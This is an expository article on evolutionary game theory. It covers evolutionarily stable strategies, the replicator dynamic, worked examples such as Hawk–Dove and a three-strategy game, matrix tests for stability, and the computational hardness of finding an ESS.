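# Evolutionarily stable strategies and the replicator dynamic: why they attract, and how the Jacobian test and perturbation bounds show it

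## Games, population states and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies whole populations instead of pairs of calculating players. Each member of the population carries a strategy, meets other members at random, and earns a payoff that depends on both strategies. Strategies that earn more become more common, which changes the mix of opponents everyone meets and therefore everyone's payoffs. In biology, the payoff is reproductive success and offspring inherit the strategy. Economists apply the same mathematics to people who copy whoever is doing well.

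A strategy is evolutionarily stable (an ESS) if, when nearly everybody uses it, any small group doing something else earns less than the rest. This definition compares payoffs but doesn't describe how a population changes over time. The replicator dynamic describes that change with a differential equation in which each strategy's share grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. The equation can therefore be used to trace where a population goes after a disturbance.

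Under the replicator dynamic, a population that starts sufficiently near an ESS always converges to it. Some states that are not evolutionarily stable also attract all nearby states. A game may have no ESS, in which case the population may cycle forever.

### Symmetric games and population states

In a symmetric game, both players choose from the same *n* pure strategies, and each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and their opponent's. A single $n \times n$ payoff matrix *A* therefore describes the game. Its entry $a_{ij}$ is the payoff to a player using strategy *i* against an opponent using strategy *j*.

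The standard example is Hawk–Dove, a stripped-down relative of the contests in Maynard Smith and Price (1973), *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, the paper that introduced the ESS. Two animals want the same resource, worth *V* in reproductive success. A Hawk escalates the fight until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove runs as soon as the opponent turns rough. Injury costs *C*, which is more than *V*. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, so each expects (*V* − *C*)/2. A Hawk takes the whole of *V* from a Dove, who gets nothing, and two Doves expect *V*/2 each. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 4, and Hawk as the first strategy, the matrix is

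$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, none negative, that sum to one. The same list has a second reading, as a population state, in which $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses pure strategy *i*. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, set out both readings: half Hawks and half Doves, or a population of identical animals that each play Hawk half the time. An opponent drawn at random behaves the same way in either case, so the payoffs are the same too. Someone who uses strategy *i* meets a *j*-player with probability $x_j$ and expects

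$$(Ax)_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j .$$

A player who mixes according to *y* has an expected payoff of $y'Ax=\sum_i y_i(Ax)_i$ against the same population, where the prime turns a column vector into a row vector. The population's average payoff is $x'Ax$.

The readings are no longer equivalent once the population starts to change. The replicator equation tracks the shares of pure types. If individuals played mixed strategies, a single point *x* would no longer describe the population, and we would need a distribution over the mixtures its members use.

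The set of all possible states is called the simplex. It is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. At a corner, everyone plays the same strategy. On an edge or side, called a face, at least one strategy is missing. The support of a state is the set of strategies with a positive share.

### Best replies and evolutionary stability

A strategy *y* is a best reply to *x* if no strategy earns more against *x*, that is, if $z'Ax\le y'Ax$ for every *z*. Because $y'Ax$ is a weighted average of the pure payoffs $(Ax)_i$, it equals the largest of them only when every pure strategy with positive weight in *y* earns that payoff. A symmetric Nash equilibrium is a state *p* that is a best reply to itself. At such a state all the pure strategies in use earn the same, and no unused one earns more.

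In Hawk–Dove, if *h* is the share of Hawks, a Hawk expects $-h+2(1-h)=2-3h$ and a Dove expects $1-h$. These payoffs are equal at the equilibrium, $h=\tfrac12$, where both are one half. Neither an all-Dove nor an all-Hawk population is an equilibrium, because a Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1, and a Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1.

But being an equilibrium does not protect the half-and-half state. Against it, every strategy whatever earns exactly one half, so a group that switches to pure Hawk loses nothing by the switch, as long as it meets only the old population. To see what happens when invaders also meet each other, let a share ε of the population play *q* while the rest play *p*. The typical opponent now plays $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon q$, and the residents' lead over the invaders is

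$$(1-\varepsilon)\,(p'Ap-q'Ap)+\varepsilon\,(p'Aq-q'Aq).$$

For small ε the first bracket decides the sign unless it is zero, and then the second bracket decides. So *p* beats every sufficiently small invasion when two conditions hold, which are the ones Maynard Smith and Price wrote down:

1. $q'Ap\le p'Ap$ for every *q* (*p* is a symmetric Nash equilibrium);
2. if $q\neq p$ and $q'Ap=p'Ap$, then $q'Aq<p'Aq$ (where an invader ties against the residents, the residents do better against the invader than it does against itself).

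A state that meets both is an ESS. The share of invaders at which the lead disappears is the invasion barrier against *q*.

In Hawk–Dove, playing Hawk with probability one half is evolutionarily stable. If invaders play Hawk with probability *k*, they tie with the residents under condition 1, so condition 2 decides. Against the invaders, Hawk earns $1-2k$ more than Dove, and the residents' probability of playing Hawk minus the invaders' is $\tfrac12-k$. The residents' advantage is the product of these differences, $\tfrac12(1-2k)^2$, which is positive for every *k* other than one half. For example, pure Hawk invaders lose 1 on average when they meet each other, while a resident who meets one loses only one half on average.

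The second condition is easy to overlook, and Maynard Smith and Price overlooked it in their 1973 paper. They wanted to explain why animals of one species so often fight by harmless conventions (male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, for example) without assuming that evolution works for the good of the species. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. One strategy, Retaliator, fights conventionally but hits back when the opponent escalates. Another, Mouse, never escalates and flees from anyone who does. Retaliator and Mouse each averaged 29.0 against Retaliator, and Maynard Smith and Price declared Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy did better. But in their results Retaliator and Mouse also each averaged 29.0 against Mouse, because neither ever starts a dangerous fight. Condition 2 requires Retaliator to do strictly better than Mouse against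 Mouse, so Retaliator is not an ESS by the definition on the next page of the same paper.

Because of this tie, Mice can accumulate by chance among Retaliators. By the paper's figures, once Mice exceed about 7 percent of the population, a third type that occasionally attacks to see who fights back does better than Retaliator.

*The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) includes an appendix by the mathematician John Haigh on whether an ESS must exist. A game with two strategies always has one, unless a player's own choice makes no difference to the payoff, but a game with three may not. Rock–paper–scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, has none. Its only symmetric Nash equilibrium plays each move a third of the time, and that mixture earns 0 against every opponent. A player who always chooses Rock also earns 0 against both the mixture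 and another Rock player, so the mixture fails condition 2, which requires a strict inequality.

### Deriving the replicator equation

Nothing so far has described change over time. Taylor and Jonker supplied that with a deliberately simple model of reproduction. Each individual keeps one pure strategy for life and has offspring, without sex, that use the same strategy. Let $N_i$ be the number of individuals who use strategy *i*, *N* the total, and $r_i$ the current growth rate of type *i*. Each type grows or shrinks exponentially at its current rate:

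$$\dot N_i=r_iN_i ,$$

where the dot stands for the rate of change over time. Adding up the types gives $\dot N=\bar r N$, with $\bar r=\sum_j x_jr_j$ the average growth rate. The share of type *i* is $x_i=N_i/N$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\dot x_i=\frac{\dot N_i}{N}-\frac{N_i}{N}\,\frac{\dot N}{N}=x_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The last step is to identify growth with payoff. If an encounter's payoff measures the offspring it adds or costs, then $r_i=(Ax)_i$ and $\bar r=x'Ax$, and the result is the replicator equation:

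$$\dot x_i=x_i\big[(Ax)_i-x'Ax\big],\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

The total *N* has dropped out, so the equation holds whether the population is growing or shrinking. A share's growth rate depends only on how its strategy's payoff compares with the average, so Doves who earn 0 spread quickly among Hawks who lose 1 on average. The average cancels in the ratio of any two shares, so $x_i/x_j$ grows at the rate $(Ax)_i-(Ax)_j$.

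The derivation treats shares as smooth quantities. This requires either a very large population or, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, reading $x_i$ as an expected value. In a small population, chance can override a modest payoff advantage.

A rest point is a state that the equation leaves unchanged, which happens exactly when all strategies in the support earn the same payoff. Every symmetric Nash equilibrium is therefore a rest point, but so is every corner of the simplex, because a population with only one type has no other type to copy. For example, all-Dove is a rest point of Hawk–Dove but not a Nash equilibrium.

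### Faces and column constants

The equation never leads outside the simplex. Summing it over all strategies gives

$$\sum_i\dot x_i=x'Ax-\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)x'Ax ,$$

which is zero whenever the shares sum to one, so they go on summing to one. And if $x_i=0$, the right-hand side for strategy *i* is zero as well, so a missing strategy stays missing. The faces of the simplex are therefore invariant: a population that starts on one remains there. In the other direction, a share that starts positive can shrink towards zero but never reaches it in finite time. The replicator dynamic selects among the strategies already present and does not create new ones. Mutation has to come in from outside, as a small push off the face.

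Adding a constant $c_j$ to every entry in column *j* of *A* leaves the replicator equation unchanged, which saves a good deal of arithmetic. Column *j* lists each strategy's payoff against a *j*-player, so in state *x* the constant changes every strategy's payoff, and therefore the average, by $c_jx_j$. The equation contains only the difference between the two, which stays the same. Best replies and both ESS conditions are also unchanged, because they only compare payoffs against the same opponent. Adding a constant to a *row* can change the dynamics, since it changes one strategy's payoff relative to the others.

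One can use this to put zeros on the diagonal of any payoff matrix. Adding 1 to the first column of the Hawk–Dove matrix and subtracting 1 from the second leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

a game in which each type earns 1 for meeting the other type and nothing for meeting its own. The change makes the coexistence of Hawks and Doves obvious, since whichever type is rarer does better.

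### Hawk–Dove in motion

With two strategies a single number describes the state. A Hawk's lead over the average is $(1-h)$ times its lead over a Dove, and the lead over a Dove is $(2-3h)-(1-h)=1-2h$. The replicator equation becomes

$$\dot h=h(1-h)(1-2h).$$

It has rest points at 0, ½ and 1. Between 0 and ½ the right-hand side is positive and Hawks increase; between ½ and 1 it is negative and they decline. The equation also has an exact solution, $(1-2h)^2=1/(1+Ke^t)$, with $K=4h_0(1-h_0)/(1-2h_0)^2$ for a starting share $h_0$ other than ½. Two trajectories calculated from it:

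| Time | Hawk share, starting at 0.10 | Hawk share, starting at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.892 |
| 4 | 0.411 | 0.710 |
| 6 | 0.467 | 0.584 |
| 8 | 0.488 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.512 |

The population that starts with 98 percent Hawks changes slowly at first because Doves, though they do far better than Hawks there, are only 2 percent of the population. Near the end, both columns approach one half in the same way. If *d* is the distance from one half, the equation becomes $\dot d=-\tfrac12 d+2d^3$, and the cubic term is negligible once *d* is small. The distance then shrinks like $e^{-t/2}$, halving about every 1.4 units of time.

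### What "stable" means

Writers use the word "stable" for several different properties. Below, *p* is a rest point, *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, |*x* − *p*| is the Euclidean distance between *x* and *p*, and all states lie in the simplex.

A state *p* is *Lyapunov stable* if populations that start near *p* stay near it. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |*x*(0) − *p*| < δ implies |*x*(*t*) − *p*| < ε for all *t* ≥ 0. The population need not return to *p*. In rock–paper–scissors, the standard example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is constant along every trajectory, so a population displaced from the centre moves around it in a closed loop, as Sigmund (2011) shows in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

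*Asymptotically stable* means Lyapunov stable and attracting, meaning that there is some δ > 0 such that |*x*(0) − *p*| < δ implies *x*(*t*) → *p* as *t* → ∞. Both conditions are needed because in some systems every nearby state converges to *p* but first moves far away from it. Throughout, "attracts nearby states" is shorthand for asymptotic stability.

A state *p* is *globally stable* if it is Lyapunov stable and *x*(*t*) → *p* from every initial state that contains all the strategies *p* uses, meaning $x_i(0)>0$ for each *i* with $p_i>0$. The condition on the initial state is necessary because a strategy that starts at zero frequency stays at zero. The half-and-half state of Hawk–Dove is globally stable.

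An ESS need not attract every population state. In a coordination game where two players earn 1 each if they match and −1 each if they do not, both pure strategies are ESSs, because a lone deviant in either population earns −1 while everyone else earns 1. The replicator equation for the share *x* of the first strategy is $\dot x=-2x(1-x)(1-2x)$, the Hawk–Dove equation with its sign reversed and its speed doubled. The population converges to the first strategy if *x* starts above one half and to the second if it starts below.

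Taylor and Jonker call a state stable if trajectories starting near it converge to it, which is a stronger condition than Lyapunov stability.

### Who proved what

The 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker contains the replicator equation, a proof that a regular ESS attracts nearby states, and a three-strategy game in which a state attracts its neighbours without being an ESS. Regularity is a mild condition which, for matrix payoffs, requires every strategy unused by the ESS to earn strictly less than the used ones. An ESS that uses all the strategies is automatically regular.

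*A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund, 1979) removes the condition. It shows that the product of the shares $x_i$, each raised to the power $p_i$, rises along every trajectory near an ESS. This result is more general but slightly weaker, because it guarantees convergence but not exponential speed.

Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, had reached the same theorem independently, as the 1979 authors acknowledged. He pointed out that their argument was incomplete for an ESS that leaves some strategy unused, and gave a proof that covers that case. He also showed that an ESS in the interior of the simplex, one that uses every strategy, attracts every interior state, so a game with such an ESS has no other attracting state. Taylor and Jonker had argued that their three-strategy game settles into a lasting cycle for some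 payoffs, but Zeeman proved that the bifurcation they relied on cannot produce one when there are only three strategies.

Schuster and Sigmund named the replicator equation in 1983. By then, chemists working on self-replicating molecules and population geneticists had encountered the same equation.

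## Finding the equilibria and testing them for evolutionary stability

Every ESS is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, so the first step is to find these equilibria by solving linear equations. Testing an equilibrium then means finding the sign of a quadratic form. This is easy unless several unused strategies do exactly as well against the equilibrium as the strategies it uses.

### One support at a time

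Since the strategies in use at an equilibrium all earn the same, the usual method goes through the possible supports one by one. For a set *T* of *k* strategies, give every other strategy a share of zero and solve

$$(Ax)_i=v\ \text{ for every } i\in T,\qquad \sum_{i\in T}x_i=1 .$$

These are *k* + 1 linear equations in *k* + 1 unknowns, the *k* shares and their common payoff *v*. If a share comes out zero or negative, *T* is not the support of a rest point. If all the shares are positive, *x* is a rest point, and it is a symmetric Nash equilibrium exactly when no strategy outside *T* earns more than *v* against *x*.

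Sometimes the equations for a support have infinitely many solutions. Testing one equilibrium per support is still enough in a two-player game, because a support with several equilibria cannot contain an ESS, as Ganzfried (2025) notes in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games*. Etessami and Lochbihler give a short proof in *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*. Suppose *s* is an ESS and *t* is a different symmetric Nash equilibrium that uses only best replies to *s*. Then *t* does as well against *s* as *s* does, so the second ESS condition requires $s'At>t'At$. But then *s* is a better reply to *t* than *t* is, so *t* is not an equilibrium. An ESS that uses every strategy is therefore the only symmetric Nash equilibrium of its game.

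*A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) gives a closed-form solution for the equilibrium in which all *n* strategies are present. Subtracting each row of *A* from the row above it gives *n* − 1 rows of payoff differences, and a row of ones is then added at the bottom. The cofactor of an entry in that last row is the determinant left after deleting the entry's row and column, with a plus or minus sign that alternates along the row. Each strategy's equilibrium share is the cofactor in its column divided by the sum of the cofactors. A unique interior rest point exists exactly when the cofactors are all positive or all negative.

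The search always finds at least one equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund prove this with the replicator equation itself, by adding a trickle of immigrants of every type:

$$\dot x_i=x_i\big[(Ax)_i-x'Ax-n\varepsilon\big]+\varepsilon .$$

The shares still sum to one, but the flow on the boundary now points inwards, so by a fixed-point theorem there is a rest point with all shares positive. At that rest point $(Ax)_i-x'Ax=n\varepsilon-\varepsilon/x_i$, which is less than $n\varepsilon$. As ε shrinks to zero, these rest points accumulate at a state where no strategy earns more than the average, which is a Nash equilibrium. A similar argument shows that the number of equilibria is odd except in degenerate games, which is a useful check when calculating them.

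### A game with one adjustable payoff

The three-strategy game that Taylor and Jonker used for their counterexample makes a good worked example, because a single payoff α controls its behaviour:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&5\\5&\alpha&0\\1&4&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

When α is below 4, the best replies form a cycle. Strategy 2 is the best reply to strategy 1, strategy 3 to strategy 2, and strategy 1 to strategy 3.

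Start with all three strategies in use. The differences between successive rows are (−3, 1 − α, 5) and (4, α − 4, −3). With a row of ones beneath them, the cofactors of the last row are 17 − 2α, 11 and 8 + α, which sum to 36 − α. The interior equilibrium is therefore

$$p=\frac{(17-2\alpha,\ 11,\ 8+\alpha)}{36-\alpha},$$

and every strategy earns (85 + α)/(36 − α) there. The middle cofactor is positive, so the other two must be positive as well, and this happens for α between −8 and 8.5. As α rises through that range, *p* moves along a straight line from (3/4, 1/4, 0) on one edge of the triangle to (0, 2/5, 3/5) on another.

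Now take strategies 1 and 2 alone. Equal payoffs require $2x_1+x_2=5x_1+\alpha x_2$, so $x_1:x_2=(1-\alpha):3$, which makes sense only for α < 1. In that state strategies 1 and 2 earn (5 − 2α)/(4 − α), while strategy 3 would earn (13 − α)/(4 − α). Strategy 3 does better unless α ≤ −8. The same steps for the other supports give the full list:

| Strategies in use | Rest point | Exists when | Nash equilibrium when |
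|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | always | never |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | always | α ≥ 4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | always | never |
| 1 and 2 | (1 − α, 3, 0)/(4 − α) | α < 1 | α ≤ −8 |
| 1 and 3 | none | never | never |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 3, α − 4)/(α − 1) | α > 4 | 4 < α ≤ 8.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (17 − 2α, 11, 8 + α)/(36 − α) | −8 < α < 8.5 | −8 < α < 8.5 |

There is one Nash equilibrium when α is between −8 and 4, and there are three when α is between 4 and 8.5, so the number is odd in both ranges.

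At α = −1 the interior equilibrium is (19, 11, 7)/37, or about 51, 30 and 19 percent. The game also has a rest point at (2/5, 3/5, 0). If nobody uses strategy 3, the population settles there, because among strategies 1 and 2 the rarer type does better, as in Hawk–Dove. But everyone there earns 7/5, while a single newcomer with strategy 3 would earn 14/5, so strategy 3 invades and the population leaves the edge.

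### What the equilibria say about the dynamic

This is one instance of a general link between Nash equilibria and the replicator dynamic, known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. In the form that Hofbauer and Sigmund give it, the theorem has four parts:

1. If *z* is a Nash equilibrium, then it is a rest point.
2. If *z* is a strict Nash equilibrium, then it is asymptotically stable.
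3. If the rest point *z* is the limit of an interior orbit as *t* → ∞, then *z* is a Nash equilibrium.
4. If the rest point *z* is (Lyapunov) stable, then it is a Nash equilibrium.

A strict Nash equilibrium is one whose only best reply is itself. It must be a pure strategy, because at a mixed equilibrium each strategy in the mixture earns the same payoff as the mixture. An interior orbit is a trajectory along which every strategy has a positive share.

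Part 2 holds because if pure strategy *i* strictly beats every other strategy when nearly everyone plays *i*, its share grows whenever it is close to one and approaches one in the limit.

Parts 3 and 4 follow from the same argument. Suppose *z* is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. Then some strategy unused at *z* earns more than the average there, and by continuity it beats the average by at least some δ > 0 everywhere near *z*. As long as a population that contains this strategy stays near *z*, the strategy's share grows at a rate of at least δ. A share cannot exceed one, so the population must eventually leave the neighbourhood. Therefore *z* is not stable, and no interior orbit converges to it.

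None of the four statements holds in reverse. A corner of the simplex is always a rest point but often not an equilibrium, and the half-and-half state of Hawk–Dove is asymptotically stable without being strict. The other two converses fail in a game from Ganzfried (2026), *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium*, in which strategy 2 earns 1 against itself and every other payoff is zero. Everybody playing strategy 1 is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can gain by switching alone. But if a few people play strategy 2, they sometimes meet each other and do better than the rest, so their share grows and the population moves away from the equilibrium.

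Chen and colleagues state part 3 more strongly, claiming that every ω-limit point of an interior orbit is a Nash equilibrium. This is false. An ω-limit point is a state that the trajectory keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however long one waits, and a trajectory can have many of them without converging to any. In rock–paper–scissors with a payoff of 0.55 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the only Nash equilibrium is the even mixture. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that every other interior orbit spirals outwards towards the boundary, passing one corner after another. All three corners and all the points on the edges between them are ω-limit points of these orbits, but none of them is a Nash equilibrium.

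The argument for part 3 fails here because it needs the population to stay near *z*. A population that passes a corner does see the better strategy grow, then it moves on, and the same strategy shrinks again elsewhere. So part 3 is safe to use only when the trajectory really does converge. (Chen and colleagues quote the theorem as background, and neither their cofactor formula nor the matrix test below depends on this clause.)

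### Three equivalent definitions of an ESS

Being a Nash equilibrium is therefore necessary for stability but far from sufficient. For matrix games there are three ways to write the stronger requirement of evolutionary stability:

1. *Two conditions.* The state *p* meets the two conditions of Maynard Smith and Price.
2. *Invasion.* For every $q\neq p$, $p'Ax>q'Ax$ when $x=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon q$ and ε is small enough.
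3. *Local superiority.* $p'Ax>x'Ax$ for every state $x\neq p$ that is close enough to *p*.

The two conditions are easiest to check against a particular opponent. Local superiority is the most useful formulation for studying the dynamic because it covers any nearby population, not just residents mixed with a single kind of invader. It means that a *p*-player would do better than the population average in any other state near *p*.

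The formula derived earlier for the residents' lead over the invaders already connects definitions 1 and 2. To get from definition 2 to definition 3, write *x* as the mixed population $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon q$. Then $p-x=\varepsilon(p-q)$, and so

$$p'Ax-x'Ax=\varepsilon\,(p'Ax-q'Ax).$$

Residents do better than the invaders exactly when they do better than the average. If *p* is locally superior, it therefore resists every *q*, because *x* is close to *p* when ε is small enough.

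The argument in the other direction has a gap, which Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund leave for the reader to fill. Each of the infinitely many invaders has its own invasion barrier, and if these barriers could be arbitrarily close to zero, there might be no single neighbourhood of *p* in which the inequality always holds.

The invasion barriers cannot shrink to zero. The line from *p* through a nearby state *x* leaves the simplex at a mixture *q* that lacks at least one of the strategies in *p*, so we need only consider invaders of this kind. They form a closed and bounded set that does not contain *p*. For any given ε, the invaders that do worse than the residents at share ε form an open subset. This subset can only grow as ε falls, because the residents' lead is linear in ε and is never negative at ε = 0. Since *p* resists every invader, these nested subsets together cover the whole set.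 By compactness one of them covers it alone, so a single ε works for all invaders.

### The test at an interior equilibrium

Local superiority still involves infinitely many states, but at an interior equilibrium it reduces to a finite calculation. Let $z=x-p$ be the displacement from equilibrium. Its entries sum to zero, so it is a tangent vector. Then

$$p'Ax-x'Ax=-z'Ax=-z'Ap-z'Az .$$

All strategies earn the same against *p*, so $z'Ap$ is that common payoff times the sum of the entries of *z*, which is zero. Only $-z'Az$ remains. An interior equilibrium is thus an ESS exactly when

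$$z'Az<0\quad\text{for every nonzero } z \text{ with } \sum_i z_i=0 .$$

John Haigh published this criterion in 1975. Doubling *z* multiplies $z'Az$ by four and does not change its sign, so if the inequality holds for small displacements, it also holds for large ones. An interior ESS therefore does better than the average in every other state, not just in nearby ones.

In Etessami and Lochbihler's version of rock–paper–scissors, for example, a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a draw pays *a*. The win and loss terms in $z'Az$ cancel, leaving $a(z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2)$. The even mixture is therefore an ESS exactly when *a* < 0, meaning that both players lose something in a draw. The game has no ESS when 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 1, and each of the three pure strategies is an ESS when *a* > 1.

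For a general matrix, it helps to get rid of the constraint on *z*. Substitute $z_n=-(z_1+\dots+z_{n-1})$ and collect terms. The result is $z'Az=w'Dw$, where *w* lists the first *n* − 1 entries of *z* and *D* is the $(n-1)\times(n-1)$ matrix with entries

$$d_{ij}=a_{ij}-a_{in}-a_{nj}+a_{nn}.$$

The entries of *w* can now be any numbers, so the symmetric matrix $D+D'$ must be negative definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are negative. This can be checked without computing eigenvalues, because it is equivalent to the determinants of the top-left blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on alternating in sign, starting with a negative one. Chen and colleagues negate the matrix, so all these determinants must be positive.

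For the worked example,

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-5\\7&\alpha-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad D+D'=\begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\2&2\alpha-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry is −2, as it should be. The determinant is −4α, which is positive only for negative α. Writing $z=(a,b,-a-b)$ shows the same thing directly:

$$z'Az=-a^2+2ab+(\alpha-1)b^2=-(a-b)^2+\alpha b^2 .$$

If α is negative, both terms are zero or less and they vanish together only at *z* = 0, so the interior equilibrium is an ESS for −8 < α < 0. If α is zero or positive, taking *a* = *b* gives the displacement $t(1,1,-2)$, for which $z'Az=\alpha t^2$. A group displaced this way uses strategies 1 and 2 a little more and strategy 3 correspondingly less. It earns the same as residents do against residents, and $\alpha t^2$ more than residents do against the group. The equilibrium is therefore not an ESS for α > 0. It also fails at α = 0, where the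 advantage is zero, because an ESS requires a strict inequality.

For each α between 0 and 4, the interior equilibrium is the only Nash equilibrium, so the game has no ESS. The equilibrium still attracts nearby states until α reaches 3.

### When some strategies are unused

The test for an equilibrium *p* on the boundary has two parts. First, every unused strategy must earn strictly less against *p* than the strategies in use. An invader who gives any weight to an unused strategy then does worse against the residents than they do, and when invaders are few, this loss outweighs any gain from meeting other invaders. The remaining invaders use only the strategies in *p*, in different proportions. The second part therefore only has to check that $z'Az<0$ for nonzero tangent vectors $z$ that involve only the strategies in use, which is the interior test applied to the smaller game made up of those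 strategies. An equilibrium that passes both parts is a regular ESS.

In the worked example with α below −8, the Nash equilibrium is a mixture of strategies 1 and 2. It passes both parts of the test because strategy 3 earns strictly less and, in the only direction to test, (1, −1, 0), $z'Az=\alpha-4$ is negative. For α above 4, strategy 2 alone is a strict Nash equilibrium, which passes automatically because there is no second strategy to mix with.

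Taylor and Jonker point out that nearly every game, in a precise mathematical sense, has only regular ESSs, because a tiny change in the payoffs breaks a tie. They add that a payoff matrix only approximates real fitness, so one may as well assume there are no ties. I think this is less reassuring than it sounds, because ties are common in games where two strategies differ only in how they respond to something that never happens at equilibrium. For example, changing the cost of an injury doesn't break the tie between Retaliator and Mouse.

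When an unused strategy does tie, the directions that lead to possible invaders are no longer the same in both senses. The share of an unused strategy can go up from zero but not down. Ganzfried gives the exact condition. Let *J* be the set of all pure best replies to *p*, used or not. Then *p* is an ESS exactly when $d'Ad<0$ for every nonzero vector *d* such that

- the entries of *d* sum to zero,
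- $d_j=0$ for every strategy outside *J*, and
- $d_j\ge 0$ for every strategy that *p* does not use.

The proof repeats the interior calculation. If $d$ is such a direction, a mutant $y=p+td$ earns the same payoff against $p$ as $p$ itself does, and $y'Ay-p'Ay=t^2d'Ad$. Every mutant that ties with $p$ in this way has this form.

Haigh had claimed a simpler condition, that the quadratic form must be negative in *all* tangent directions among the best replies. This is sufficient, but in 1980 Abakuks showed that it isn't necessary when two or more unused strategies are also best replies. With one such strategy, the sign restriction makes no difference, because *d* and −*d* give the same value of $d'Ad$ and one of the two always has a non-negative entry for the unused strategy. With two, there are directions in which one unused share rises while the other falls. Neither such a direction nor its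 opposite leads to a possible population, so a strategy can be evolutionarily stable even if the quadratic form is positive there.

Here is a small game in which this matters:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&-1&-2\\0&-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Against a population that plays strategy 1, every strategy earns zero. An invader with shares $q_2$ and $q_3$ of the other two strategies earns $-q_2^2-4q_2q_3-q_3^2$ against itself. This is negative for any invader, while strategy 1 earns zero against the invader, so strategy 1 is an ESS. Strategy 1 would fail Haigh's criterion because the same expression equals +2 at $q_2=1$ and $q_3=-1$, but that rejection would be a mistake because shares can't be negative.

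In matrix form, let *m* be a strategy that *p* uses, and let *D* be the matrix computed as before over the strategies in *J* other than *m*, with *m* in the role of strategy *n*. Etessami and Lochbihler, building on work by Immanuel Bomze, show that *p* is an ESS exactly when $w'Dw<0$ for every nonzero *w* whose entries for unused strategies are non-negative. A matrix is strictly copositive if its quadratic form is positive for all nonzero non-negative vectors, so this is a copositivity condition on −*D* in which the entries of *w* for strategies in use can have either sign. For a pure *p* with two tying rivals, the condition reduces to three inequalities that can be checked by hand: $d_{11}<0$, $d_{22}<0$ and $d_{12}+d_{21}<2\sqrt{d_{11}d_{22}}$. In the game above, these are −1 < 0, −1 < 0 and −4 < 2.

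At two values of α in the worked example, strategies tie and an equilibrium changes status. At α = −8 the equilibrium is (3/4, 1/4, 0), and all three strategies earn 7/4 against it. Since $-(a-b)^2-8b^2$ is negative for every nonzero tangent vector, the state is an ESS, though not a regular one. At α = 4, strategy 3 ties with strategy 2 in a population that plays only strategy 2. Strategy 3 earns 3 against itself and strategy 2 earns 0 against strategy 3, so strategy 2 is not an ESS there. The game has exactly one ESS for negative α, none for α from 0 to 4, and one (pure strategy 2) for α above 4.

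On a computer, rounding makes it hard to tell whether two payoffs are equal or only nearly equal. Ganzfried suggests treating any strategy whose payoff is within, say, 0.00001 of the best as tied for best, and requiring the quadratic form to stay below −0.00001 over unit vectors. A state that satisfies the Nash conditions exactly and passes this stricter test is an ESS. Some ESSs fail the test, so failing does not prove that a state is unstable.

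### Why the general problem is hard

For a game with three or four strategies, all of this takes minutes, but the work grows quickly with the number of strategies. A game with $n$ strategies has $2^n-1$ possible supports, which is 7 for three strategies, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. At an equilibrium with many ties, there is also no known fast general way to check copositivity, although checking that a matrix is negative definite is quick at any size.

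A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Etessami and Lochbihler showed that deciding whether a game has a regular ESS is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and as hard as any other problem there. Given the right support, one can quickly solve the linear equations and run the definiteness test, so the difficulty lies in finding the support. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game whose ESSs correspond one to one to the ways of making the formula true.

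Without regularity, even checking a single candidate is hard. Etessami and Lochbihler prove this using the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network contains a clique of *k* points, meaning *k* points that are all joined to one another.

Given a network, make each point a strategy. Two different points earn 1 against each other if a line joins them and 0 if not, and a point earns 0 against itself. Then add a strategy called *a*. Every point earns 1 against *a*, just as *a* does against itself, so all the points tie. Against any point, *a* earns (*k* − 1)/*k*. An invading group that spreads itself evenly over a clique of *d* points earns (*d* − 1)/*d* against itself, since a member scores every time except when it meets its own point. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, no mixture of points can do better than this if *d* is the size of the largest clique. So *a* resists all invaders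 exactly when the largest clique has fewer than *k* points, and anyone who could quickly recognise an ESS could quickly solve the clique problem. (Two further strategies, identical to each other, make sure that the game has no other ESS.)

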